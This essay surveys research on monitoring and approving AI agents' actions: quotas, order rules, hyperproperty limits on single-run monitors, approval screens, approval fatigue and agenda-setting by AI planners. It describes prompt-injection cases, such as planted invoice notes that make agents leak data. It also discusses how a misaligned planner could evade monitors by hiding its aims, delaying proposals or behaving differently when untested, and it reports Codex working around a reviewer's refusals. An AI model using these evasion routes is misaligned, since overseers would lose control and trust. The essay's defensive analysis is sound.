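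Even a correct total does not ensure the money is spent on the right things. As Dongol points out, a budget limits how many calls happen but not which ones. If a hidden line in a PDF gets the planner to spend the last €480 of the week on a fake bill, the monitor will block the genuine €340 bill that comes next.

A count can also be wrong because earlier steps have removed items from it. Kurady and colleagues imagine an insurer that sends any application with three or more material problems to a senior underwriter. An application arrives with four. One program treats two addresses as the same property, another treats a past loss as a duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The final check finds only one problem and does not refer the case. Each program did its assigned task, but together they made a decision reserved for the underwriter. Kurady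 and colleagues recommend counting again from the original documents, although someone still has to judge which problems are material. They did not test their proposals experimentally.

### Rules about order

A harmless action can become harmful later. Sistla and colleagues describe an agent that uploads a status report to an outside website, adds data from a confidential inventory to the report, and then repeats the upload command. Their monitor, Tether, allows the first upload but blocks the second, because it marks the report as sensitive once the confidential data is in it. Tether also tracks the data through any temporary files.

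Some rules of this kind need very little memory. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, represents the rule "send no messages after reading a file" as a machine with two states. It starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In the second state, it accepts any action except sending a message.

### Agenra

*Agenra* combines quotas, rules about order and single-use approvals. Its core, written in Lean, checks every call, and its designers proved properties of the functions that do the checking. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, once. The application requires the text to come from a function that selects the approved fields, and the address to come from a particular directory. When the agent proposes to send the message, the core takes these steps:

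1. It retrieves the text and checks its classification and origin.
2. It compares the recipient with the address from the directory.
3. It checks that the user's permissions and the application's own ceiling both have a send left.
4. It deducts the send from both, and only then does the mail tool run.

A failed attempt still counts, since the monitor may not know whether the message went out. A message to two recipients uses two sends.

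Agenra's quotas limit the number of actions within one task, not the total spent. The invoice firm could keep spending within €10,000 by allowing 20 payments of at most €500 each, but a planner with many small bills would reach the 20-payment limit long before it had spent €10,000.

Quotas can also make a policy harder to change safely, because widening one permission can block legitimate actions that were allowed before. Suppose the grant contains two single-use permissions, the first to pay the plumber and the second to pay the stationer. Someone widens the first so that it covers either supplier. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so if the planner pays the stationer first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer pay the plumber. It could also use the remaining permission to pay the stationer twice.

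Agenra therefore checks whether a new policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one permitted. Its designers tested it on 51 policy changes they wrote. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that did not. A certified policy is not necessarily safe. When the designers raised Alice's quota from one send to two, Agenra certified the change, and the agent could send the report twice.

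The designers also tried to make two language models send Alice the confidential version. Without a guard, Qwen did so in 15 of 20 attempts and Hermes in 1 of 20. With Agenra, neither did. A simpler guard written by hand for this task did equally well, so the result is not evidence that the proofs made a difference. The attacks also disrupted the work. Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks and Hermes 10, with or without a guard.

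These trials used an earlier policy that did not restrict where the text came from. When the designers replayed the agents' calls, that policy accepted five calls with text from the wrong source, all of which the handwritten guard refused. The designers then added the missing rule. The proofs could not have revealed that it was missing. They also assume that calls arrive one at a time, so they do not cover Peng and Wu's simultaneous transfers.

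### What a monitor cannot learn from one run

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt it before a violation. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if an observer can judge each run without looking at other runs, and if every run that breaks the policy does so at a definite point, after which nothing can undo the violation. The weekly limit is a safety property because the violation occurs at the payment that takes the total past €10,000.

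A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot enforce the rule "The planner eventually pays every genuine bill." The rule is never definitely broken, because however late a bill is, the planner might still pay it tomorrow. A 30-day deadline would set a definite point at which the rule is broken, but the monitor still could not enforce it, because it cannot make a negligent planner pay, and halting the planner does not keep the deadline from passing.

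Schneider's result also excludes policies about what may influence an output. To decide whether a secret affected a message, an observer has to know what the message would have been in another run with a different secret.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a general theory of such policies. An ordinary policy specifies which individual runs are acceptable, while a hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are acceptable, each set containing every run a particular system might produce. For example, a company may promise that its average response time over all runs is below one second. A single three-second response doesn't show whether the company has broken its promise, because the other responses may have been fast.

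A policy is called k-safety if k runs are always enough to prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that stores a secret in k parts and must never release all of them. Each of k runs might release a different part, and together they would reveal the secret. A monitor that kept its memory between runs could prevent this by recording which parts had been released. Memory helps less when proving a violation requires comparing two runs and the second never takes place.

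### The scheduling assistant

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. Its main example is an assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting. The user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy.

Suppose a user is free in slots 10 and 11 and busy at another time. Her assistant offers slot 10 if the busy time is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it is a confidential job interview. Either message is acceptable, since it contains only a free slot. But a colleague who knew the pattern could infer from an offer of slot 11 that she had an interview.

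Pandey and colleagues call this a compositional authorisation failure. It can take two forms:

- In a single run, every action passes its own check, but the run as a whole breaks the overall policy.
- In a group of runs, every action in every run passes its own check, but the runs together break the overall policy.

The $90 purchases are an example of the first form, and the scheduling assistant is an example of the second.

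Their overall policy covers the user's intent, the purpose of a disclosure, the origin of data, consent and delegated authority. Purpose is the part that requires a comparison between runs. A set of runs S satisfies the purpose condition if, for every pair of runs t and t′ in S:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and any other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the sensitive material the agent may read, such as the full calendar. D keeps only the part of hi(t) that the agent may use for that purpose, in this case whether each slot is free. The agent's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps the features of it that matter to the policy, such as which slots it offers and to whom.

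Two runs with the same ordinary inputs and the same authorised information must disclose the same things. The two scheduling runs differ only in the reason for the busy time, yet the assistant offers different slots, which breaks this condition.

Theorem 3 states that a monitor which judges single runs and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this condition. The proof takes three steps:

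1. Consider any run by itself. The only run to compare it with is itself, so its disclosures match and it satisfies the condition.
2. Every run is therefore compliant when judged alone, and an alarm about any single run is a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, including both runs of a violating pair.

The result holds no matter how intelligent the monitor is, but it depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant wrote in its notes, "Avoid slot 10, because the interview is confidential." A monitor that read this note would have good reason to stop the message, but under the theorem's definition that would still be a false alarm.

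Theorem 4 does not rely on this definition. It concerns agents that behave partly at random, as language models usually do. One assistant might choose between the two free slots at random, while another chooses according to the private reason. Both will sometimes offer slot 11, so a monitor that checks only the authorised calendar and the message cannot tell them apart. The theorem assumes that the monitor cannot see the private reason or how the agent chooses, so it does not apply to a monitor that can read the assistant's notes.

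Comparing runs helps, but it does not give certainty when the agent's behavior is random. According to Theorem 5, no finite number of samples can always distinguish an assistant that ignores the reason from one that is very slightly influenced by it.

### Nine judges and one live agent

Pandey and colleagues built AL-Synth, a program that uses a logic solver, not a language model, to search for the shortest example of each kind of failure. To find a purpose violation, it runs two copies of a simple model with the same authorised information but different private reasons, and looks for a difference in what they disclose. The shortest example had three actions per run: collect the calendar, summarise it and report a slot. In a version built with LangGraph, a guard that checked each action allowed all three in both runs.

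They then asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to act as the monitor. Each judged ten scenarios three times, for 270 trials.

| What the models judged | Trials in which they objected |
|---|---|
| The two leaking runs, one action at a time | 3 of 270 |
| Two harmless runs, one action at a time | 3 of 270 |
| An action that openly forwarded data to an outsider | 270 of 270 |
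| The two leaking runs, shown together | 257 of 270 |

The models could recognise the leak when they had both runs, but not when they judged each action separately. Llama-4-Maverick made all 13 misses in the last row. These pairs were unusually easy to compare because Pandey and colleagues made them identical except for the reason and the slot. The counts include no harmless pairs shown together, so they do not measure how often the comparison would raise a false alarm.

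The experiment with a live agent tested the other form of failure, in which one run gradually discloses more than the user agreed to. Qwen3-30B did this in 22 of 60 runs of a calendar task. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A composition-aware guard, which tracked everything disclosed so far and stopped the agent at the agreed limit, reduced the failures to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

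These 22 failures are strong evidence that monitors should keep a running total, but they don't support Theorem 3, because a monitor could detect each of them within a single run.

Pandey and colleagues also compared six existing guardrails against eight classes of failure. Requiring approval for each tool call covered none of the classes, CaMeL covered five, and FIDES and SAFEFLOW each covered seven. All six missed the scheduling problem because none compares one run with another. The researchers assessed published designs without running the software and gave each design the benefit of the doubt, so real performance could be worse on the other classes.

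Finally, they tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked private information. Over 80 scheduling episodes, they kept the free and busy times fixed and varied only the private reason. The model did not leak the reason. It also refused all ten planted requests to forward data to the wrong person, and stayed within the user's consent in all ten consent tests.

Even with no leaks in 80 episodes, the true leak rate could be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence, or 26% with only ten episodes. Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a current model, and the tests of Agenra already used Sonnet 5.5. Since the good result came from the model's behaviour and not from a monitor, an overseer would have to repeat the audit for each new model.

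### When such policies matter

The scheduling problem arises only if an agent knows something it should not use and has a choice that could reveal it. Most of the invoice firm's rules do not involve this situation. A monitor with enough memory can enforce spending limits, required approvals and rules about the order of steps. It can also enforce the referral thresholds that concern Kurady and colleagues, provided it has the original records.

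Rules against discrimination are a more important example. Suppose a bank's agent must not let an applicant's religion affect a loan decision. One refusal is not enough to tell whether religion affected it, because the agent might also have refused an applicant with the same finances and a different religion. Pandey and colleagues have not measured how often such problems occur in realistic work, and their examples are synthetic.

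Someone also has to decide what a purpose allows, such as whether the assistant may avoid the free slot just before the user's flight on Tuesday afternoon. She might welcome that, even though it reveals something about her day. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that defining D and α may take considerable human judgement. Theorem 3 holds for any definition that leaves the agent some freedom, but a poor definition will make an auditor look for the wrong thing.

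This happened in their own audit of Sonnet 4.6. The first analysis found a statistically significant leak, but the model had offered the same slots whatever the private reason. The software had counted a word that appeared more often in one set of replies because of a difference in phrasing, and nothing had leaked under their intended definition of α.

An overseer can sometimes avoid the problem by removing the assistant's choice. If the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot, a monitor can work out that slot from the free and busy times and refuse any other. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way, by enforcing a stricter policy. The stricter policy also rules out harmless choices, such as leaving the user time for lunch.

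### The price of a false alarm

If the assistant must keep some freedom to choose, Pandey and colleagues see three ways to detect violations: accept false alarms, compare runs while the assistant works, or audit it offline.

A monitor that blocked every message once the assistant had read a private reason would miss no leaks, but it would also block every invitation. Less drastic monitors are possible because a single run can contain some evidence of a leak. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that the best possible accuracy depends on how much clean and leaking systems' outputs differ. Suppose a leaking assistant offers slot 11 in 90% of runs and a clean one offers it in 10%. A monitor that flags every offer of slot 11 would catch 90% of the leaking runs and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones. If both offered slot 11 equally often, the monitor could do no better than guess.

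Whether a 10% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many false alarms it produces and how much trouble each one causes. The invoice firm makes 60 payments a month, so it would have six false alarms to review. An assistant that sends 2,000 invitations would produce 200.

An alarm is less disruptive if it only makes the agent pause. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks any breach of an explicit rule but responds to unusual levels of activity by holding the action and asking the agent to reconsider. It then raises the alarm threshold by half so that it does not keep interrupting. After four such pauses, the threshold is about five times its original value. This may suit a careful agent that has drifted into doing too much, but a misaligned planner could continue after each pause.

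Comparing runs also raises false alarms, because a language model may answer the same request differently for no important reason. In Xu's tests, a broad comparison of responses wrongly flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. Comparing only the part the user had asked for raised few false alarms but missed 98.6% of leaks in the rest of the response.

An offline audit does not delay anyone's work, but it needs many samples. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant leaks in fewer than one run in a thousand, an auditor would need about 3,000 runs without a leak. The result also holds outside the audit only if the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and a misaligned one may not.

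Prevention avoids these difficulties. Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each disclosure from the authorised information alone. For the scheduling assistant, ordinary software could reduce the calendar to free and busy times, and a model that had never seen why the user was busy could choose the slot. The choice could not depend on the interview, even if the model were misaligned. This adds a step, and the assistant can no longer use private information in ways the user would like, such as keeping the hour before the interview clear.

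## Approval by a person and the power to choose what is proposed

When a rule cannot settle a case, many systems send it to a person, such as the manager who reviews the invoice firm's payments above €500. She can use knowledge that no rule contains, such as whether the plumber does good work. But she has to judge each payment by what the screen shows her, and she can only accept or refuse what the planner proposes.

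### Consent to a description

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that people always consent to an action under some description. Their consent does not extend to the action's consequences, its logical implications or the details the description leaves out. For example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test has not consented to hearing bad news if nobody explained what a positive result would mean.

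Suppose the manager approves a €900 payment to the plumber for a boiler repair. Under the plumber's terms, paying the bill also renews a yearly service contract. Everything on her screen was true, but she consented to a repair bill, not to another year of service. O'Neill distrusts the reply that someone who does not object has tacitly agreed, because people also stay silent when they have not noticed or understood what is happening.

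O'Neill doubts that a longer screen would solve the problem, because patients already receive more information than they can absorb. Researchers can test directly whether longer approval screens help.

### Four ways to ask for approval

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case much like the invoice firm's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains a planted instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending it would break the user's instruction only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

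Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation and designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make such violations easier to see. The screen repeats the user's restriction word for word. Below that, it shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from trusted software rather than the agent's own account. A short statement then describes the combined effect, in this case beginning, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer must compare the effect with the restriction.

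Eighty volunteers recruited through social media tested the design, each using one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the proposals broke the user's policy.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
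| The same, with the exact arguments of the call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's policy and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the log, which gave reviewers more facts and reduced unsafe approvals by 27 compared with the conventional prompt. The ledger reduced them by another 10. However, reviewers with the log took more than twice as long over each decision.

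The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising those facts around consequences. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it remains unclear whether organising the facts this way helped. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with either screen. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

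The even split between safe and unsafe proposals also makes the results hard to apply to ordinary work. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 proposals were unsafe and reviewers with the ledger performed as they did in the study. They would stop seven or eight of the ten, but they would also refuse about 140 harmless proposals. They might also become less strict after seeing hundreds of harmless proposals and miss more of the unsafe ones.

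### What the ledger's monitor can decide alone

The ledger's statement is only as reliable as the record behind it. A monitor builds this record by tracking the provenance of each file. It then classifies each proposal as allowed, a violation, or, when the record is incomplete, unknown.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless proposals. The monitor needed its running record of earlier steps to detect most cumulative violations, detecting 69 of 80 with the record and only 16 without it.

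They then used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknown cases. An agent built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B caused unauthorised effects in 52 of 120 attacked runs (43.3%) without the gate and in 6 (5.0%) with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the gate and 100 with it. Results for a second small model were similar.

These figures assume that the monitor has a full record of what the agent does. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Blocking every unknown case also reduced the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. The person would then review only the cases that the software could not decide.

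### Binding an approval to what runs

An approval is also useless if the system then does something other than what was approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) studies this gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without assuming any attacker. In one example, a developer approves a command that saves the current changes to a project's history, but a script in the project adds all the changed files before every save. When the agent later issues exactly the approved command, it also saves a file of private notes that the developer meant to leave out.

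This happened in 9 of 20 runs. Wang had set up the script and the notes for the test, so the rate is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary projects. But the agent did nothing wrong in those runs, and the text of the command matched the approval exactly.

Wang built a token that ties an approval to one person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time. In replays of recorded runs, the token stopped one agent from using another's approval and stopped approvals from carrying over to a different session. It made almost no difference to the saved notes, because every field in the token was correct. To catch that effect, a monitor has to observe the results of a command, as Tether does.

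Approval is easier to bind to a payment because the payee and the amount describe most of what matters. In European payment law, Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* already requires that the payer be made aware of both, and that the code confirming a payment be "specific to the amount of the payment transaction and the payee". If the manager confirms €900 to the plumber, her code cannot be used to send €9,000 or to pay someone else.

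The description on the screen needs a reliable source too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that trusted code should write it from the call itself. The paper accepts that a person can still approve a harmful effect that the screen describes truthfully.

### Approval fatigue

Even a complete and accurate approval screen does not help a person who has stopped reading it. Claude Code originally asked its users for approval before running commands or changing files, and people who answer such requests all day pay less attention to them over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

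According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands deserved refusal.

In one experiment, a research company hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. Auto mode, Claude Code's model-based monitor, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

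Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than a real developer because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the gap is very large. Hossain's volunteers did much better with a conventional prompt, refusing 45% of the unsafe proposals, but reviewing proposals was their only task and half of the proposals were unsafe. A manager who approves payments between meetings is probably more like the testers than the volunteers.

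Approval fatigue can also lead people to grant broader permissions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Each choice replaces a series of individual approvals with a standing permission that perhaps nobody will ever review.

Some developers therefore ask people less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a second AI agent to review requests from Codex, its coding agent. In a sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the remaining three. Answering three questions instead of 720 gives a user time to think about each one.

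The reviewer's mistakes then matter more. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went too far with no attacker involved, such as unintended data transfers. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it for protection from a planner that deliberately hides its aims, because such a planner can make a harmful request look harmless.

Another way to ask fewer questions is to have people approve plans instead of single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of the permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they want the work done differently, but they do seem to read them. The disadvantage, which follows from O'Neill's argument, is that a plan describes the work in general terms, so someone who approves it has consented to fewer of the details.

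### When the approver understands every proposal

Even if the screen is complete, the manager reads all of it, and the executor does exactly what she approves, the planner still chooses which proposals she sees.

Political scientists call the power to choose what is proposed agenda-setting power. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. The officials want to spend as much as possible, so they propose the largest budget that a majority will prefer to the fallback.

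The logic is easiest to see with a single approver. Let v be the outcome she would like best and q the outcome if she refuses, which is the status quo. If she cares only about how far the outcome is from v, she accepts a proposal x when:

|x − v| ≤ |q − v|

If the status quo q is below her ideal v, the highest proposal she will accept is 2v − q. Suppose her ideal is 0 and the status quo is −4. She will accept anything up to +4, so a proposer who wants a high number proposes +4, which leaves her as far from her ideal as refusing would. If the status quo is −1, she will accept nothing above +1. Her ideal is the same in both cases, but the proposer can get a higher number when the status quo is worse for her.

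The invoice firm might ask its planner to draft orders for printer paper and rate the planner by the discounts it obtains. Larger orders earn larger discounts, so the planner prefers them. The manager wants 40 boxes, and she dislikes ten too many as much as ten too few. If refusing leaves her with no paper, she will accept an order for up to 80 boxes. If the firm has a standing order for 30 boxes that continues when she refuses, she will accept at most 50.

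Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. Yet under standard cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the state of the old one.

They also suggest that "zero-base" budgeting, in which an agency's funding falls to nothing unless legislators renew it, might increase budgets. Legislators who would hate to lose a service may accept an inflated request to keep it. A fallback budget above zero would control spending better in such cases.

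This is a problem for the advice to refuse by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975 and ScopeGate follows. That advice is sensible when doing nothing is safe, but when the firm urgently needs something, requiring approval for every action gives the planner the strongest bargaining position.

The model makes several assumptions:

- The proposer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and nobody else may make another.
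- There is a single vote, with no later rounds.
- The proposer knows exactly what the voters want.
- The voters know what they would get from the proposal and from the fallback.
- The law fixes the fallback, so the proposer cannot change it.

The formula 2v − q also assumes that the approver dislikes an excess as much as a shortfall of the same size. Romer and Rosenthal's own results do not need this assumption, and those results cover many voters with different preferences. But the paper is mainly theoretical. It proposes a test using school budgets in Oregon, where each district's fallback depends on a figure from 1916, but reports no results from that test.

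A planner may start without information about the manager's limit, and if it proposes too large an order, the status quo remains. Over many orders, it could learn the limit from what she accepts and refuses. Repeated orders also help the manager, who might refuse one oversized order to discourage another.

The last assumption matters most for a planner that runs every day. If the planner is responsible for noticing when stocks are low, it can wait to propose an order until the paper has nearly run out. Refusing then carries a greater risk of running out, so the manager will accept a larger order. A monitor that only checks proposals cannot prevent this, because the planner worsens the status quo by proposing nothing.

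### Formal and real authority

The manager in that example knows exactly what she wants but cannot get it. In a complicated decision, she may not know which option is best. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). A superior who can overrule a subordinate may still approve whatever he recommends if he knows much more than she does.

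In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project or none. All the projects look alike until someone investigates them. At least one would be disastrous for each party, so a superior who knows nothing will not pick one at random. Let E be the probability that the superior learns what each project is worth, and e the probability that the subordinate does. There are three cases:

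1. With probability E, the superior is informed and picks the project she likes best.
2. With probability (1 − E) × e, only the subordinate is informed. He recommends the project he likes best, and she approves it.
3. With probability (1 − E) × (1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the superior decides in 20% of cases and nothing happens in 8%. In the remaining 72%, the subordinate's preferred project goes ahead:

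(1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72

The superior has formal authority in every case, but the subordinate has real authority in the 72% of cases where the superior has no better information than his recommendation.

She is not being lazy or foolish when she approves it. Let B be her profit from the best project for her, and α the fraction of B that she expects from the subordinate's favourite. Before the cost of investigating, her expected profit is:

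E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

If α is 0.5, this comes to 0.2B + 0.36B, or 0.56B. If she refused everything she had not investigated herself, she would get only 0.2B.

This depends on α being positive, which means that the subordinate's favourite project is on average worth something to the manager. Aghion and Tirole assume this. The assumption is plausible for an employee who wants a more interesting project than his employer does, but the overseer of a misaligned planner does not know whether it holds. If α were negative, the manager would do better to refuse every project she had not investigated.

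In the model, the manager and the subordinate are also each either fully informed or completely ignorant. Both choose how hard to investigate, and the subordinate makes less effort when he expects the manager to overrule him. Close supervision therefore means that he brings her fewer ideas. An AI planner might work just as hard however often the manager overrules it, and the firm would then lose less by checking its proposals closely.

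Overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common in firms that use AI agents. A superior with many subordinates can investigate less of what each one proposes, and an AI planner can write proposals much faster than a manager can study them. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior also investigates less when there is less time to benefit from the decision. They add that a subordinate might therefore delay proposing an option that he prefers but that would not suit his superior, although the delay could make her suspicious.

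A second approver may not solve this. If two managers share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to check the proposal and may hope the other has. Aghion and Tirole find that this can give the subordinate more real authority, at least when checking more thoroughly does not become burdensome too quickly. Managers with different interests have more reason to check for themselves.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that advise managers. A system that selects the options and describes their trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision. The theory explains how this could happen, but it does not measure how often it happens.

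### Influence is not misuse of a grant

The manager approved the order for 80 boxes of paper. She knew the quantity and the price, and she knew that refusing would leave the firm with no paper. Nobody deceived her, and the executor did only what she had agreed to. The planner proposed the order, which it had permission to do. The result shows that the planner has influence over her decisions, but not that it misused its permission.

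The same is true of the projects approved in Aghion and Tirole's model. The superior knows that the subordinate has his own preferences, and she approves his choice because she expects to gain from it. Nobody broke a rule, so a security log of these decisions would contain no violation. But approval is only one of the three senses of "authorised", and the firm may still conclude that 80 boxes did not serve its purpose.

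The case would be different if the planner had falsely told the manager that the supplier's minimum order was now 80 boxes. She would have consented to a false description, and O'Neill argues that such consent does not justify the action. Omissions are harder to judge. A planner cannot mention every supplier in the country, but if it knows of one that sells 40 boxes at the same price per box and does not mention it, the manager's choice is less informed than it looks.

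### What weakens the proposer

The simplest remedy for an oversized order is to let the manager change the number. If she can replace 80 with 40 before approving, the planner no longer controls the agenda. This works for a quantity or a price, which she can set without help. But she would need to know nearly as much as the planner does to rewrite a plan for moving the firm's accounts to a new bank.

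She can also ask for rival proposals, which gives each proposer a reason to offer something closer to what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal leave open whether competition for the right to propose would remove all of the proposer's advantage. Much depends on what the competitors want. If two copies of the same planner both prefer large orders and neither cares whose proposal wins, neither has a reason to go below 80 boxes. The firm would do better to rate the second planner by how little unused stock it leaves. Proposers with opposing aims also have a reason to point out what the other left out, and *Behavioural feasible set* cites economic work on how this kind of competition limits the selective presentation of information.

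A good default helps even when there is only one planner. With the standing order for 30 boxes, the manager can refuse a bad proposal without running out of paper. The standing order has to run without the planner, or the planner could let it lapse. Someone also has to keep the order up to date, or the firm will go on receiving 30 boxes even if it comes to need only ten.

A manager reduces the planner's real authority by gathering information independently. If her chance of being informed rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the planner's stays at 0.9, the planner's choice goes ahead in 45% of cases instead of 72%. She needs time to gather this information and the power to act on it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that a person's approval is meaningful only if she can inspect the evidence, request further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. Explanations and confidence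 scores from the AI system are a poor substitute because they have not reliably improved the decisions that people and AI systems make together.

The manager can sometimes make the planner do part of the checking. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the subordinate's possible projects would cost the superior money. If she can easily verify his evidence, she can refuse to approve a proposal until he proves that it is not the harmful one, without having to find the best project herself. Before approving the plumber's €900, the manager could require a completion report signed by the tenant whose boiler he repaired, sent to her directly so that the planner cannot alter it.
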